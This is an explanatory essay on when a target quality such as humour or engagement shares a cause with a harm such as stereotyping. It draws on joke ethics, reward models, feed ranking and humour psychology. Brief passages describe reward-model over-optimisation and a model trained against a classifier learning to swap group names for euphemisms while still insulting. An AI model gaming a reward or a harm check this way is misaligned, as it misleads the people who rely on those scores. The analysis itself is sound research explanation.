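# When the target quality and the harm share a causal mechanism

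## What does it mean for a quality and a harm to share a cause?

Comedians, advertisers, novelists and social media companies all try to increase some property of what they present to people, such as how funny, persuasive or vivid it is, or how well it holds attention. That property is the target quality. The features that raise it often do harm too. A joke may rely on an ethnic stereotype, a speech on a falsehood, or a popular post on hostility. When a target quality and a harm tend to rise and fall together, for whatever reason, the two show coupling. Coupling is an old problem in the ethics of humour and rhetoric. It is now also a practical problem for engineers who train language models (the programs behind chatbots) or rank posts in a feed, because increasing a measured quality across millions of texts tends to increase any harm coupled with it. Whether they can keep the quality and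 remove the harm depends on why the two go together.

*Just Joking* (Gaut, 1998), a philosopher's essay on the ethics of humour, repeats a mild joke in which someone asks how many New Yorkers it takes to change a light bulb and is told, "None of your damned business."

This is funny partly because it is surprising. The listener expects a number, and "none" seems to supply one before the answer turns into a brush-off. But the brush-off makes sense only to a listener who has heard that New Yorkers are rude. If the joke were about people from Ottawa, the answer would still be surprising, but nothing would explain it. So the stereotype contributes to the humour. It is less clear that the insult does. Recognising the belief about New Yorkers is different from enjoying seeing them put down, and as Gaut points out, members of the group sometimes tell such jokes about themselves.

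The ingredients of a joke also don't simply add up. Gaut separates a joke's intellectual side (the pun, the upset expectation) from the side that engages feeling. His example is a bad-taste joke about a leper whose wit lies wholly in a pun. The disgusting image adds no wit, but the pun would be less funny without it. There may therefore be no good answer to what percentage of a laugh comes from the insult, even when the insult matters.

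### Four arrangements

A correlation between two things suggests that one causes the other or that something else causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* describes this principle but says it does not seem to hold universally. For a quality and a harm, four causal arrangements are worth distinguishing.

In the simplest one the harm itself produces the quality:

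*stereotype → insult → laugh*

On one view, people laugh at a joke because it puts somebody down. Gaut, who rejects this view, summarizes it as "Remove its cruelty, and its humor vanishes." He replies that its defenders mistake aggression for viciousness, and that people often relish a cutting remark for its accuracy against a target who deserves it. If the view is right about a given joke, removing the insult makes the joke unfunny, and no harmless replacement can make it funny again, because only another insult would do that.

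With a shared cause, one feature of the content produces both the quality and the harm:

*insult ← stereotype → laugh*

Here the stereotype is a shortcut that makes the five-word punchline immediately understandable, but it also repeats the claim that New Yorkers are rude. Deleting the stereotype makes the joke unfunny whether the humor comes from the shortcut or from the insult, so deletion alone can't distinguish the two. Replacing the New Yorkers with spies can, because the refusal to answer makes sense again without insulting anyone. Another test is to keep the text but block the insult, by having a New Yorker tell the joke to other New Yorkers. If they laugh as much as outsiders do, the insult wasn't producing the laugh.

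However, changing a joke's target can redirect its contempt without removing it. Jokes about stupidity feature the Irish in Britain, Poles or Californians in the United States, and Newfoundlanders in Canada. The ease of the swap suggests that the nationality adds little to the humour, but Gaut cautions that such a joke still expresses an attitude towards people who really are stupid.

A by-product comes from the same source as the quality but does nothing to produce it. The source in this case is the search for a laugh:

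*insult ← stock material ← search for a laugh → clever twist → laugh*

A comedian who needs twenty jokes by Friday goes to stock material, where good twists come with mocking accents and remarks about somebody's mother. The comedian can cut the accent from a joke without weakening the twist, but the next joke will have an accent too if it comes from the same place. Editing therefore removes the by-product from only one text, and keeping it out of later texts requires changing the search.

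The quality can also cause the harm. People repeat a funny joke more often than a dull one, so any insult in it reaches more people. This increases the harm, but it doesn't make the insult any more necessary to the joke.

Finally, the two may merely occur together, in the data or in the taste of the people who rate it:

*funniness score ← choice of jokes or raters → insult score*

Suppose an archive draws on one internet forum whose funniest writers also happened to be its rudest. Humor and insults will appear together throughout the archive, even though none of the jokes needed the insult. Or suppose the raters dislike New Yorkers and click "funny" on jokes that insult them, when they mean "true". If the insult were removed, ordinary listeners would laugh as much as before, but the score from that panel, or from a model fitted to that archive, would fall. So a lower score alone is poor evidence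 that a joke has become less funny.

Most real cases will be mixtures, and it takes removal and substitution tests with proper measurements to say in what proportions.

### How a model picks up whatever raters reward

A language model begins as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large model at this stage that was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. Fine-tuning is further training that turns such a program into one that answers questions. Developers first show it examples of questions with good answers and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that each next word of the example becomes more probable.

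Examples are a clumsy way to teach funniness, which people recognise more easily than they can specify. So developers collect comparisons. A rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one, and the developers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model refitted to give each output a single number. If output A scores a and output B scores b, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

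P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if the first option leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices.

Suppose raters choose the insulting version of a joke in 60 of 100 pairs that are otherwise alike. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores the insulting version higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41 points. This gap is the same whether the raters laughed at the insult, laughed at a surprise that the stereotype made possible, or clicked out of dislike for New Yorkers. All four arrangements can produce the same gap in the reward model's scores.

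The last step uses the score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-n selection is simpler. It generates n outputs, keeps the one with the highest score, and leaves the model unchanged. If developers fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, the method becomes rejection sampling. Lambert reports that rejection sampling commonly uses 10 to 30 or more outputs per request.

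Selection can make an infrequent behavior much more frequent. As an extreme case, suppose one output in ten contains an insult and the reward model always ranks such outputs first. The best of ten outputs will contain an insult whenever any of the ten does, which happens 65% of the time. With twenty outputs, this rises to 88%.

Every stage introduces errors. Raters favour longer answers, familiar formatting and agreement with their own opinions, and they give too much weight to how an answer begins. The reward model adds its own errors. For example, repeating certain rare words can raise an answer's score without making the answer better. Lambert treats the reward as a proxy at best, and optimising hard for it produces answers that score well without serving the intended purpose.

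### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender, the software that orders a feed, works from behaviour instead of stated preferences. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, it first cuts the pool of possible posts to a few hundred. Prediction models then estimate how likely the user is to like, share or answer each one, largely from what similar users did with similar posts. A weighted sum turns the estimates into a ranking. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) writes the sum for Instagram as

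s(c) = Σ w_j · p_j(c),

where c is a candidate post, p_j(c) is the prediction for one kind of engagement (a like, say, or time spent) and w_j is the weight that engineers give to that kind.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the version of the algorithm that X, formerly Twitter, made public in 2023 gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 1% of a reply. On these three terms (the full sum has others, including predicted negative feedback), it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. An insulting post with chances of 4%, 1% and 4% scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.57 and ranks higher, because a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. In August 2026 X published new weights, with replies at 5.0. If the other two weights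 are unchanged, the scores become 0.12 and 0.23. The insulting post still ranks higher, though by less, and the reply weight would have to drop below about 1.3 for the pleasant post to come first.

Engagement can also mislead about value in a cruder way. The Knight First Amendment Institute attributes advertisements showing earwax and toenail fungus to optimising for clicks. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertisement counts as a success, and the click count doesn't include the people it disgusted. Platforms correct for some of this. Meta combines more than 100 prediction models in Facebook's feed, some fitted to surveys that ask whether a post was "worth your time".

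### How people and programs score harm

To reduce a harm, engineers need a number for it too. The number often comes from a classifier, a model trained on examples labelled by people to estimate the probability that a text is, for instance, hate speech. Platforms use these scores to rank posts lower in the feed, and chatbot companies put similar filters in front of their models.

Classifiers miss some insults that use innocent vocabulary, such as the light-bulb joke, which contains no slur for a word-based filter to detect. They also flag harmless text. The best-known errors of a similar kind are from 2023, when chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Lambert attributes those refusals partly to how companies deployed the models, not only to training. When the harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful. A classifier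 that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other posts will flag 288 in total, and fewer than a third of those will be hateful.

An error in the harm score can make training look successful when the quality and the harm are still coupled. If a classifier reacts mainly to the names of groups, for example, a model trained to lower its score may learn to replace a group's name with "people from a certain big city". Its jokes would then score lower for stereotyping and stay funny, but they would still insult the group.

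Human raters understand context better, but they disagree, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether to treat their disagreement as noise or as information. Asking the same person to rate how funny and how offensive a joke is can also bias the scores. A reader who is offended may mark the joke unfunny out of annoyance, while one who enjoys it may see no offence in it. Both tendencies push the two scores in opposite directions and can hide a real link between humour and offence.

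### Separation, trade-off and the Pareto frontier

In a hypothetical test, a panel rates five joke-writing systems for funniness from 0 to 100 and measures the share of each system's jokes that stereotype a group.

| System | Funniness | Jokes that stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5% |
| B | 62 | 10% |
| C | 70 | 20% |
| D | 60 | 25% |
| E | 74 | 40% |

System D is a poor choice however one weighs funniness against stereotyping, since B is funnier and stereotypes less. The other four systems form the Pareto frontier, which means that no system on the list is funnier than any of them without also stereotyping more. Moving from D to B is separation, because stereotyping falls without any loss of funniness. Along the frontier, reducing stereotyping always reduces funniness too, but the rate varies. Going from E to C gives up 4 points of funniness to avoid 20 percentage points of stereotyping,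 which many people would consider a good trade, or even separation if they count 70 as close enough to 74. Going from B to A gives up 12 points of funniness to avoid 5 percentage points of stereotyping.

A frontier describes the options somebody has tried. If someone added a sixth system with a funniness of 74 and stereotyping in 10% of its jokes, B, C and E would all drop off the frontier. The trade-off between them was real for anyone choosing among the five, but it didn't show that funnier jokes must stereotype more. If the insult itself produces the laugh, engineers should never find such a sixth system, whereas a better search should find one if the insult is a by-product. The improvement from D to B doesn't show which explanation is right, because a badly built system can leave room for improvement under any of the four arrangements.

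### Audience and setting

The stereotyping column also assumes an audience. Gini (2019) quotes the philosopher Ted Cohen, who says a joke's humour depends "absolutely upon who tells the joke and who hears it". The injury depends on them too, so Gaut judges particular tellings of a joke rather than its text. Jewish and Black comedians sometimes use much the same stereotypes about themselves as racists do, but with a quite different attitude. The setting can change the humour as well as the harm. Sick jokes about babies may amuse a room of loving parents but fall flat if the teller is a child molester.

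New Statesman (2018) treats the teller's intention as decisive. The butt of a joke may laugh when the teller means to cheer, but will predictably be indignant when the teller uses the same script to demean. The magazine Arts & Opinion similarly distinguishes racial humour, which is about race, from racist humour, which also violates norms about how to treat people. A classifier that receives only the words of a joke has to give it the same score whatever the teller intends.

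The quality and the harm can be coupled in a text in one setting but not in another. The New Yorker joke is harmless at a New York office party but nasty in a letter rejecting a New Yorker for a job. If most of system D's stereotypes concern New Yorkers, and a panel of New Yorkers finds only 3% of its jokes objectionable, then D, which has the worst trade-off in the table, joins the frontier for that panel and displaces A.

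## How can one tell whether they can be separated?

One test anyone can run is to replace the New Yorkers in the light-bulb joke with spies, tell both versions and compare the laughs. Most of the evidence linking a quality to a harm comes from a weaker method, in which researchers score existing texts for both and find that the scores rise together.

That correlation isn't enough to tell how much quality would be lost by removing the harm. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of texts in which the most negative ones also happen to contain the most typos. A reward model that penalises typos will score the negative texts lower even if sentiment has no effect on its scores. The forum archive whose funniest writers were also its rudest would mislead a researcher in the same way. A correlation can also be missing when the harm does contribute to the quality. If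 insults make jokes funnier, but comedians who rely on them put less work into the twist, the two effects can cancel and leave no correlation, even though removing the insults would make the jokes less funny.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes the natural effect of an insult, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect, which is the effect of the insult alone when the surrounding text is held fixed. Separation depends on the isolated effect. Researchers can estimate it from existing texts only if each kind of surrounding text occurs both with and without the insult. If every joke with a certain twist also contains an insult, collecting more of those jokes won't separate the effect of the insult from that of the twist. Describing the surrounding text in more detail makes the comparison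 fairer, but it also reduces the number of texts that match, eventually to none.

Some isolated effects may not make sense. *Text-Transport* (2023) covers only natural effects because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and it is hard to say what optimism would be without it. Mockery without any disrespect may be a similar case. Where the isolated effect does make sense, the surest way to measure it is to write the missing texts, which have one quality without the other.

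### Three tests

A removal test removes the harmful feature, keeps the rest of the text fixed and measures the quality again. If the quality doesn't fall, it didn't depend on the feature in that text. If it falls, the reason is unclear, because the deleted words may have also served another purpose, as the New Yorkers did.

A substitution test replaces the harmful part of a joke with something harmless. If the joke is still funny, it didn't need the harm, and one successful substitute is enough to show this. A failed substitution is weaker evidence, because the substitute may have been a poor choice.

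In an addition test, the experimenter adds the harmful feature to a text and changes nothing else. If quality rises, the feature contributes something, but the test doesn't show whether the harm itself does. If quality doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant or the text may already have had enough of it, so the test works best on a text that has none.

With a sound measure of quality, the causal arrangements predict these results:

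| Arrangement | Remove the feature | Substitute a harmless one | Add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm produces the quality | Quality falls | Quality stays low | Quality rises |
| Shared cause | Quality falls | Quality recovers | Quality rises |
| By-product | No change | No change | No change |
| Mere co-occurrence | No change | No change | No change |

Only substitution distinguishes the top two rows. No edit to a single text can distinguish the bottom two, so one has to change how the texts are produced, for example by giving the comedian more time, and see whether the insults return.

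All three tests depend on what the experimenter changes. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) gives the example of total cholesterol. Some diet experiments found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one of which raises the risk while the other lowers it, and different diets had raised different kinds. "Offensiveness" could easily be a similar sum. If one experimenter adds a slur and another adds a cruel but accurate observation, they might report opposite effects on funniness.

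Keeping the rest of the text fixed is also difficult. Reber and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite film reviews and compared the scores that a reward model gave them. To test the method, they chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a review starts with a vowel, and planted typos only in the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and, without being asked, corrected the typos. The new version scored −5.6, so anyone comparing it with the original would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the right answer, zero, because neither contains the typos.

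A removal test on jokes can use the same trick by comparing the cleaned-up joke with a version in which the model has put the insult back. The trick relies on the model making the same accidental changes when it removes an insult as when it restores one, which is doubtful. A model trained not to give offence may remove an insult neatly but write a feeble one, which would make insults look less useful than they are.

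Removing a feature from texts that have it can have a larger or smaller effect than adding it to texts that lack it, as Reber and colleagues also note. A joke built around an insult is much less funny without it, while a joke about a parrot may be no funnier with an added insult to the parrot's owner. The average of these two effects would not be an accurate estimate of either one.

Mistaking a correlation for an effect can lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Reber and colleagues found that reward models' apparent bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. They also examined a reward model designed to reduce such biases. Its improvement on length was smaller than it looked, and the fix may have accidentally penalised complexity.

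### How much quality does a ban on harm cost?

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, gives a sense of the amounts involved. The content is described by a vector x, which lists how far each feature, such as surprise or insult, departs from the present text. The vector has a fixed length r, which limits how far the writer can go. The gain in quality is a weighted sum of the features, a·x, and the increase in harm is another weighted sum, b·x. The angle between the weight vectors a and b is θ. If θ is small, mostly the same features raise both quality and harm, but if it is a right angle, the writer can pursue quality without raising harm.

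With no limit on harm, the best x points in the direction of a, and the gain is r|a|. Now suppose that harm may not rise. Split a into a part along b, with length |a| cos θ, and a part a⊥ at right angles to b, with length |a| sin θ. For any x,

a·x = |a| cos θ · (b·x / |b|) + a⊥·x.

Since b·x can't be positive, the first term can't add anything when cos θ is positive. The second term is at most r|a| sin θ, and the writer reaches this by pointing x along a⊥, which leaves harm unchanged. The ban therefore leaves a fraction sin θ of the attainable gain. *OrthAlign* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, confining updates to directions at right angles to those that matter most for safety.

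Suppose a unit of surprise adds 0.87 points of funniness, a unit of insult adds 0.5, and only insult does harm. The cosine is 0.5. With r = 10, the funniest choice is 8.7 units of surprise and 5 of insult, for a gain of 10 points. A writer who avoids insults can use 10 units of surprise and gain 8.7. Insults supplied a quarter of the original gain, but banning them reduces the gain by only about an eighth, because the writer uses more surprise instead.

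A partial limit is cheaper still. The middle column below allows harm to rise half as much as it would with no limit.

| Cosine of θ | Gain kept if the rise in harm is halved | Gain kept if harm may not rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

The first half of the reduction removes less of the gain than the second half does, except in the bottom row, where the two weight vectors point the same way. At a cosine of 0.5, the first half removes 4% of the gain and the second half removes another 10%.

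The correlation between the target quality and the harm equals the cosine only if the features vary independently of each other and by equal amounts. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 between toxicity and humour ratings in machine-written jokes. If the cosine were also 0.21, banning toxicity would lose about 2% of the gain. In the forum archive, however, the correlation could be 0.8 while the cosine is zero, and a ban would lose none of the gain.

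Breeders of potatoes for crisps face this problem because they want a high yield and a light colour after frying without later maturity, but late plants tend to yield more. Endelman (2023) studied 943 potato lines in *Fully efficient, two-stage analysis of multi-environment trials with directional dominance* and found a genetic correlation of 0.57 between yield and late maturity. Selecting for yield and colour alone would improve yield by 0.53 genetic standard deviations and colour by 0.52, but would delay maturity by 0.47. If breeders allow no delay, the gain in yield drops to 0.30, while the gain in colour is almost the same, at 0.51.

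The two gains together fall to 77% of their former total. Endelman's correlations imply a correlation of 0.57 between the combined target and lateness, for which the sine formula predicts 82%. The two figures are fairly close, given that breeders select on estimates of a plant's genetic value rather than the value itself. But nearly all of the loss is in yield, so the restriction would be a large sacrifice for a breeder who cared only about yield.

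The model fails when features interact. In Gaut's leper joke, the value of the disgusting image depends on the pun. In the light-bulb joke, funniness is closer to the product of surprise and recognition than to their sum. Without recognition the joke isn't funny, however surprising the answer, so the formula could give 87% when the correct figure is zero.

A correlation test also fails when only the extremes matter. Suppose there are equal numbers of clean and insulting jokes, and the funniness of each kind follows a bell curve with an average of 50. The standard deviation is 10 for the clean jokes and 15 for the insulting ones. Insult and funniness are then uncorrelated, but 2.3% of the insulting jokes score above 80 and only 0.13% of the clean ones do. A program that keeps only jokes above 80 will keep about 17 insulting jokes for each clean one.

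### What a harm-blind scorer gives up

Unlike a writer, who can look for a different joke, a scorer has to judge the jokes it receives. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), a paper on fairness in machine learning, proves a bound for classifiers that give yes-or-no verdicts on members of two groups. The groups have different base rates, meaning that the correct answer is yes more often in one than in the other. If the verdicts are statistically independent of group membership, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates.

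To prove this, suppose the correct answer is yes for a share p of one group and a share q of the other, and the classifier outputs yes for the same share v of both. Its error rate must be at least |p − v| in the first group, because its share of yeses is off by that amount, and at least |q − v| in the second for the same reason. For any v, the two error rates add up to at least |p − q|, so at least one of them is half that difference or more.

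The groups can be kinds of joke. In the study by Dogra and colleagues, a language model rated 80.9% of strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, against 68.7% of jokes without a stereotype. A scorer that approves both kinds equally often must have error rates on the two kinds that sum to at least 12.2 percentage points. If it approves 75% of each, for example, it disagrees with the rater on at least 5.9% of the stereotypical jokes and 6.3% of the others. An error here is only a disagreement with that rater, so if the rater rates stereotypical jokes too highly, some of the errors correct its mistakes.

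Hiding the stereotype from the scorer isn't enough to make its verdicts independent of it. Zhao and Gordon point out that a classifier with no access to race or gender can still be biased because other information correlates with them. For example, a joke about a stingy uncle in Aberdeen uses the stereotype without the word "Scottish". But developers may not need full independence. If they allow approval rates to differ by 5 points, the same argument lowers the minimum from 12.2 to 7.2. If they require only equal error rates in the two groups, the minimum drops to zero, since a perfect scorer makes no errors in either.

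Stricter requirements can make the scorer useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers features that carry no information about the group, either overall or among cases with the same correct answer. If base rates differ, such features can't predict the correct answer. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of hilarious jokes and 40% of the rest, whether or not they contain a stereotype. Because a larger share of the jokes with stereotypes are hilarious, the phrase will be about 2.4 percentage points more common in jokes with stereotypes, so it carries a little information about the group. Only phrases that are equally common in hilarious jokes and the rest avoid this, and they can't help the scorer tell the two apart.

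The bound applies to a fixed set of jokes with fixed ratings, so none of this limits a joke writer, who can leave out stereotypes and write more jokes. If 68.7% of drafts without a stereotype are hilarious and drafts succeed independently, two such drafts give a 90% chance of at least one hilarious joke, compared with 80.9% for a single joke with a strong stereotype.

### Goods that come only with bads

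In the most pessimistic case, a good output and a bad one are what environmental economists call null-joint, meaning that producers can avoid the bad one entirely only by making none of the good one. Coal-fired power is an example, because burning coal produces carbon dioxide. The idea belongs to the literature on joint production. In that literature, *Environmental Decision Models with Joint Outputs* (Färe and Grosskopf, 1995) treated pollution as an output of the same process as the goods, whereas earlier researchers had modelled it as an input.

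A single funny joke that hurts nobody refutes the claim that laughter can't be separated from cruelty. Physics supports the similar claim about coal, but no conservation law applies to jokes. The claim could still be true of something narrower than humour in general, such as a roast, where the audience has come to hear the guest of honour insulted.

Even when null-jointness holds, it rules out only removing the harm completely. A factory might eliminate 99% of its pollution at little cost and be unable to eliminate the last 1%. Economists often add a second assumption, that producers can always cut both outputs in the same proportion but can't cut the bad one alone without giving something up. This doesn't settle how much they would have to give up. In the model above, halving the harm also halves the gain only when the cosine is 1.

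### Why examples alone are not enough

Developers cannot, in general, skip the tests by giving a program a huge number of unlabeled jokes and letting it discover wit and insult as separate factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unsupervised learning, which uses examples without labels, cannot in general produce a disentangled representation, in which each number tracks one underlying factor.

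Suppose wit, w, and insult, i, vary independently across jokes, both on the same bell curve centered at zero. Define brashness as (w + i)/√2 and delicacy as (w − i)/√2. These also vary independently on that bell curve, and they describe any joke as well as wit and insult do. The jokes alone therefore give a program no basis for choosing wit and insult over brashness and delicacy. If the program uses brashness and delicacy, a developer who increases brashness to get more wit will also get more insult.

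Locatello and colleagues showed that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent, continuously varying factors, whatever their distributions. Their theorem doesn't cover correlated factors, though they expect a similar result there. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate factors. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

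The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have a structure that helps. But *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that separation still requires either an assumption about that structure or some labels. Funniness ratings are a kind of label, but they don't show which part of a funny joke was the insult. A removal test provides that information by producing pairs of jokes that differ only in the insult.

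### What makes separation possible

Separation is easiest when there is a harmless substitute, which in the vector model is an extra feature that adds to quality but not to harm. Suppose that at first only insult makes a joke funny, so the cosine is 1 and banning insults leaves no humor. If somebody then discovers that absurdity works just as well, a writer who uses only absurdity can make jokes as funny as the insulting ones were. Mixing the two would make them about 41% funnier, so a trade-off remains for anyone who wants the maximum.

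When a harm depends on context, it can be separated from the target quality without changing the text. A horror film that gives a six-year-old nightmares may not harm an adult, so an age limit protects the child without making the film less frightening. This works only if the distributor knows who will receive the text, and a joke posted in public can reach the people it mocks within minutes.

The harm may also come later in the causal chain than the quality. A persuasive salesman can talk a customer into a bad purchase, but a law that lets the customer return it within two weeks limits the damage without making the salesman any less persuasive. Similarly, a messaging service can limit how often people forward a funny rumour without changing the rumour. But when a class laughs at a pupil's stammer, the laughter is itself the harm, so there is no later step to block.

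## Is a joke or a satire funnier because it hurts someone?

Aggressive cartoons tend to be funnier than gentle ones. Clark McCauley and colleagues (1983) ran six studies in which one group of people rated magazine cartoons for aggressiveness and a separate group rated them for funniness. The two ratings were positively correlated in all six studies, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.90. Using separate groups avoided the bias that comes from asking one person for both ratings, but it couldn't correct for how editors selected the cartoons. If editors printed gentle cartoons readily but aggressive ones only when they were very funny, the same correlation would appear even if aggression didn't make cartoons funnier.

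### Does a laugh need a victim?

According to superiority theory, the oldest theory of humour, a joke is funnier because it hurts someone. Plato traced laughter to malice, and Thomas Hobbes described it as "sudden glory" at finding ourselves better than others, or than we used to be. Charles Gruner, a communication scholar who has defended the theory at length, treats every joke as a contest with a winner and a loser. If he is right, the harm produces the humour, and a joke without a loser can't be funny.

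However, Gruner's losers don't have to be real. He thinks people can laugh at their own past stupidity, and he describes the aggression in jokes as playful. The theory is also very hard to test, because it can be stretched to find a loser in any joke. In one cartoon, a plumber plugs a leaking pipe with his finger and water pours out of his ear. Gruner suggests that viewers are laughing at the damage to the plumber's brain, though most people would call the cartoon harmless nonsense.

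In his 1905 book on jokes, Sigmund Freud distinguished innocent jokes, which please through cleverness alone, from tendentious jokes, which also release a sexual or aggressive impulse. The listener's conscience would normally hold that impulse back, but the cleverness distracts the listener. In one joke that psychologists use to illustrate the idea, a man complains that the janitor has slept with every woman in the building except one. His wife guesses that the exception must be stuck-up Mrs. Johnson on the third floor. Listeners who are busy working out what the wife has just admitted can enjoy the husband's humiliation without feeling guilty. So Freud thought an insult could make a joke funnier, but he thought the same of a sexual theme with no victim.

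Most studies have found that people who suppress their aggression enjoy hostile jokes less than others do, whereas Freud's theory implies that they should enjoy them most. When Donn Byrne (1956) showed cartoons to male psychiatric patients, those the staff considered hostile found the hostile cartoons funnier than the compliant patients did. The idea that a joke works by distracting the conscience has better evidence. Gollob and Levine (1967) asked women to rate some cartoons, explain why they were funny, and rate them again. On the second rating, the very aggressive cartoons scored lower than the mildly aggressive and nonsensical ones. Explaining any joke may make it less funny, but the effect seems to have been strongest for the very aggressive cartoons.

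Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant (1980) kept the idea of distraction without the Freudian unconscious. In their misattribution theory, people enjoy the misfortunes of those they dislike but know they shouldn't gloat. If something odd happens at the same moment, they can tell themselves they are laughing at that.

To test this, Zillmann and Bryant had a female experimenter treat some participants rudely and others normally. Some participants then saw her spill hot tea on herself as a jack-in-the-box popped up. Others saw the spill while the box stayed shut, or saw the toy pop up without a spill. Participants she had treated rudely who saw both the spill and the toy laughed and smiled much more than everyone else. Removing either the spill or the toy greatly reduced the laughter, so the misfortune did contribute, at least when it happened to somebody the audience resented. It is less clear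 whether people mistook the reason for their laughter, because the toy may have just made the accident look like part of a game.

The game explanation is close to the theory in *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010), which is that people find something funny when they see it as both a violation and benign at the same time. A violation is anything that threatens a person's sense of how the world ought to be. Attacks can be violations, but so can puns, which break conventions of language. Tickling is a mock attack, and it stops being funny if the tickler seems to mean it. In this theory, a joke has to break a norm but doesn't have to hurt anyone. Hurting someone should even make it less funny, because the violation is then harder to see as benign.

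### Changing the harm and keeping the story

McGraw and Warren tested the theory with short stories about misconduct. In one study, 66 people on a university campus read four stories in two versions each. In one, for instance, a son either buries his father's ashes or snorts them. On average, 44% of readers said that the version with misconduct made them laugh, compared with 5% for the other version. The story with the clearest victims, in which the bride's mother pockets the staff's tips at a wedding, made the fewest people laugh (32%). The story that made the most people laugh (62%) was about a company that hires a rabbi to advertise pork, which only 21% of readers thought was wrong. Four stories are too few to establish a pattern, but these give no sign that a story is funnier when someone gets hurt.

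Three further experiments varied how benign a violation would seem.

| Violation | More benign case | Less benign case |
|---|---|---|
| A man takes sexual pleasure in contact with his kitten | The kitten purrs: 61% amused | The kitten whines: 28% amused |
| A church raffles off a large car to attract members | Readers who never attend church: 92% amused | Churchgoers: 62% amused |
| A man has sex with a supermarket chicken, then cooks it | Readers who have just plotted two points far apart: 73% amused | Readers who have plotted them close together: 39% amused |

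The kitten experiment is an addition test, because the two versions differ only in whether the animal seems to suffer. When the kitten purred, 11 of 18 readers were amused, compared with 5 of 18 when it seemed to suffer. The same proportion of readers thought the behaviour wrong (72%) or disgusting (94%) in both versions. But only 36 undergraduates took part, and if one fewer had found the purring version amusing, the difference in amusement would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

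The church experiment is weaker evidence that humor requires a violation. When a credit union held the raffle, 56% of readers found it amusing, compared with 72% when a church did, and that difference could easily be due to chance. McGraw and Warren suspect that some readers were laughing at the name of the car, a Hummer, which can also refer to a sexual act.

Plotting the points on the graph was supposed to make readers feel psychologically distant from the chicken or close to it. This method is fragile. Harold Pashler and colleagues (2012) tried to reproduce two other reported effects of the same plotting task and found neither.

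Later work on distance relied less on such cues. McGraw and other colleagues (2012) found that severe misfortunes, such as being hit by a car, become funnier with distance, while minor mishaps, such as stubbing a toe, are funnier up close. The same group also collected ratings of jokes about Hurricane Sandy over about 100 days. Rice (2024) recounts in *Why Disparagement Humor Is Funny* that the jokes became funnier for a while after the storm and then less funny.

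The hurricane had done the same damage whenever people heard the jokes, but it seemed more threatening to them at some times than at others. A violation has to seem benign to the person who laughs. It can seem benign because nobody gets hurt, as with the purring kitten, or because the listener doesn't care about the victim, which is why a roomful of bigots may find a cruel joke benign. McGraw and Warren's theory therefore doesn't imply that the funniest jokes are harmless.

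Fictional pain can also make a joke funnier. Deckers and Carr (1986) collected ratings of a wide range of cartoons and found that funniness correlated with the victim's pain but not with the aggressor's hostility. Funniness rose as the pain increased to a moderate level, then levelled off. Bryant (1977), however, compared put-downs and found moderately hostile ones funnier than mild or intense ones, even when he controlled for how fair the retort was. If that holds generally, a comedian can make an intensely hostile put-down both kinder and funnier by toning it down.

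### Changing the target or the audience

Zillmann and Cantor (1972) gave students and middle-aged business and professional people jokes about unequal pairs, such as a father and son or an employer and employee. The students preferred jokes in which the subordinate mocked the superior, and the older group preferred the reverse. Both groups read the same jokes, so a difference in wit can't explain why their preferences differed.

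Whether people belong to the mocked group doesn't reliably predict whether they will laugh. Middleton (1959) found that Black participants enjoyed anti-Black jokes as much as white participants did. He speculated that his mostly middle-class Black participants didn't identify with the poor characters in the jokes. Cantor (1976) found that both women and men preferred jokes in which a man got the last laugh over a woman to jokes in which a woman put down a man. Such results led Zillmann and Cantor to look at people's attitudes towards the target instead of their group membership.

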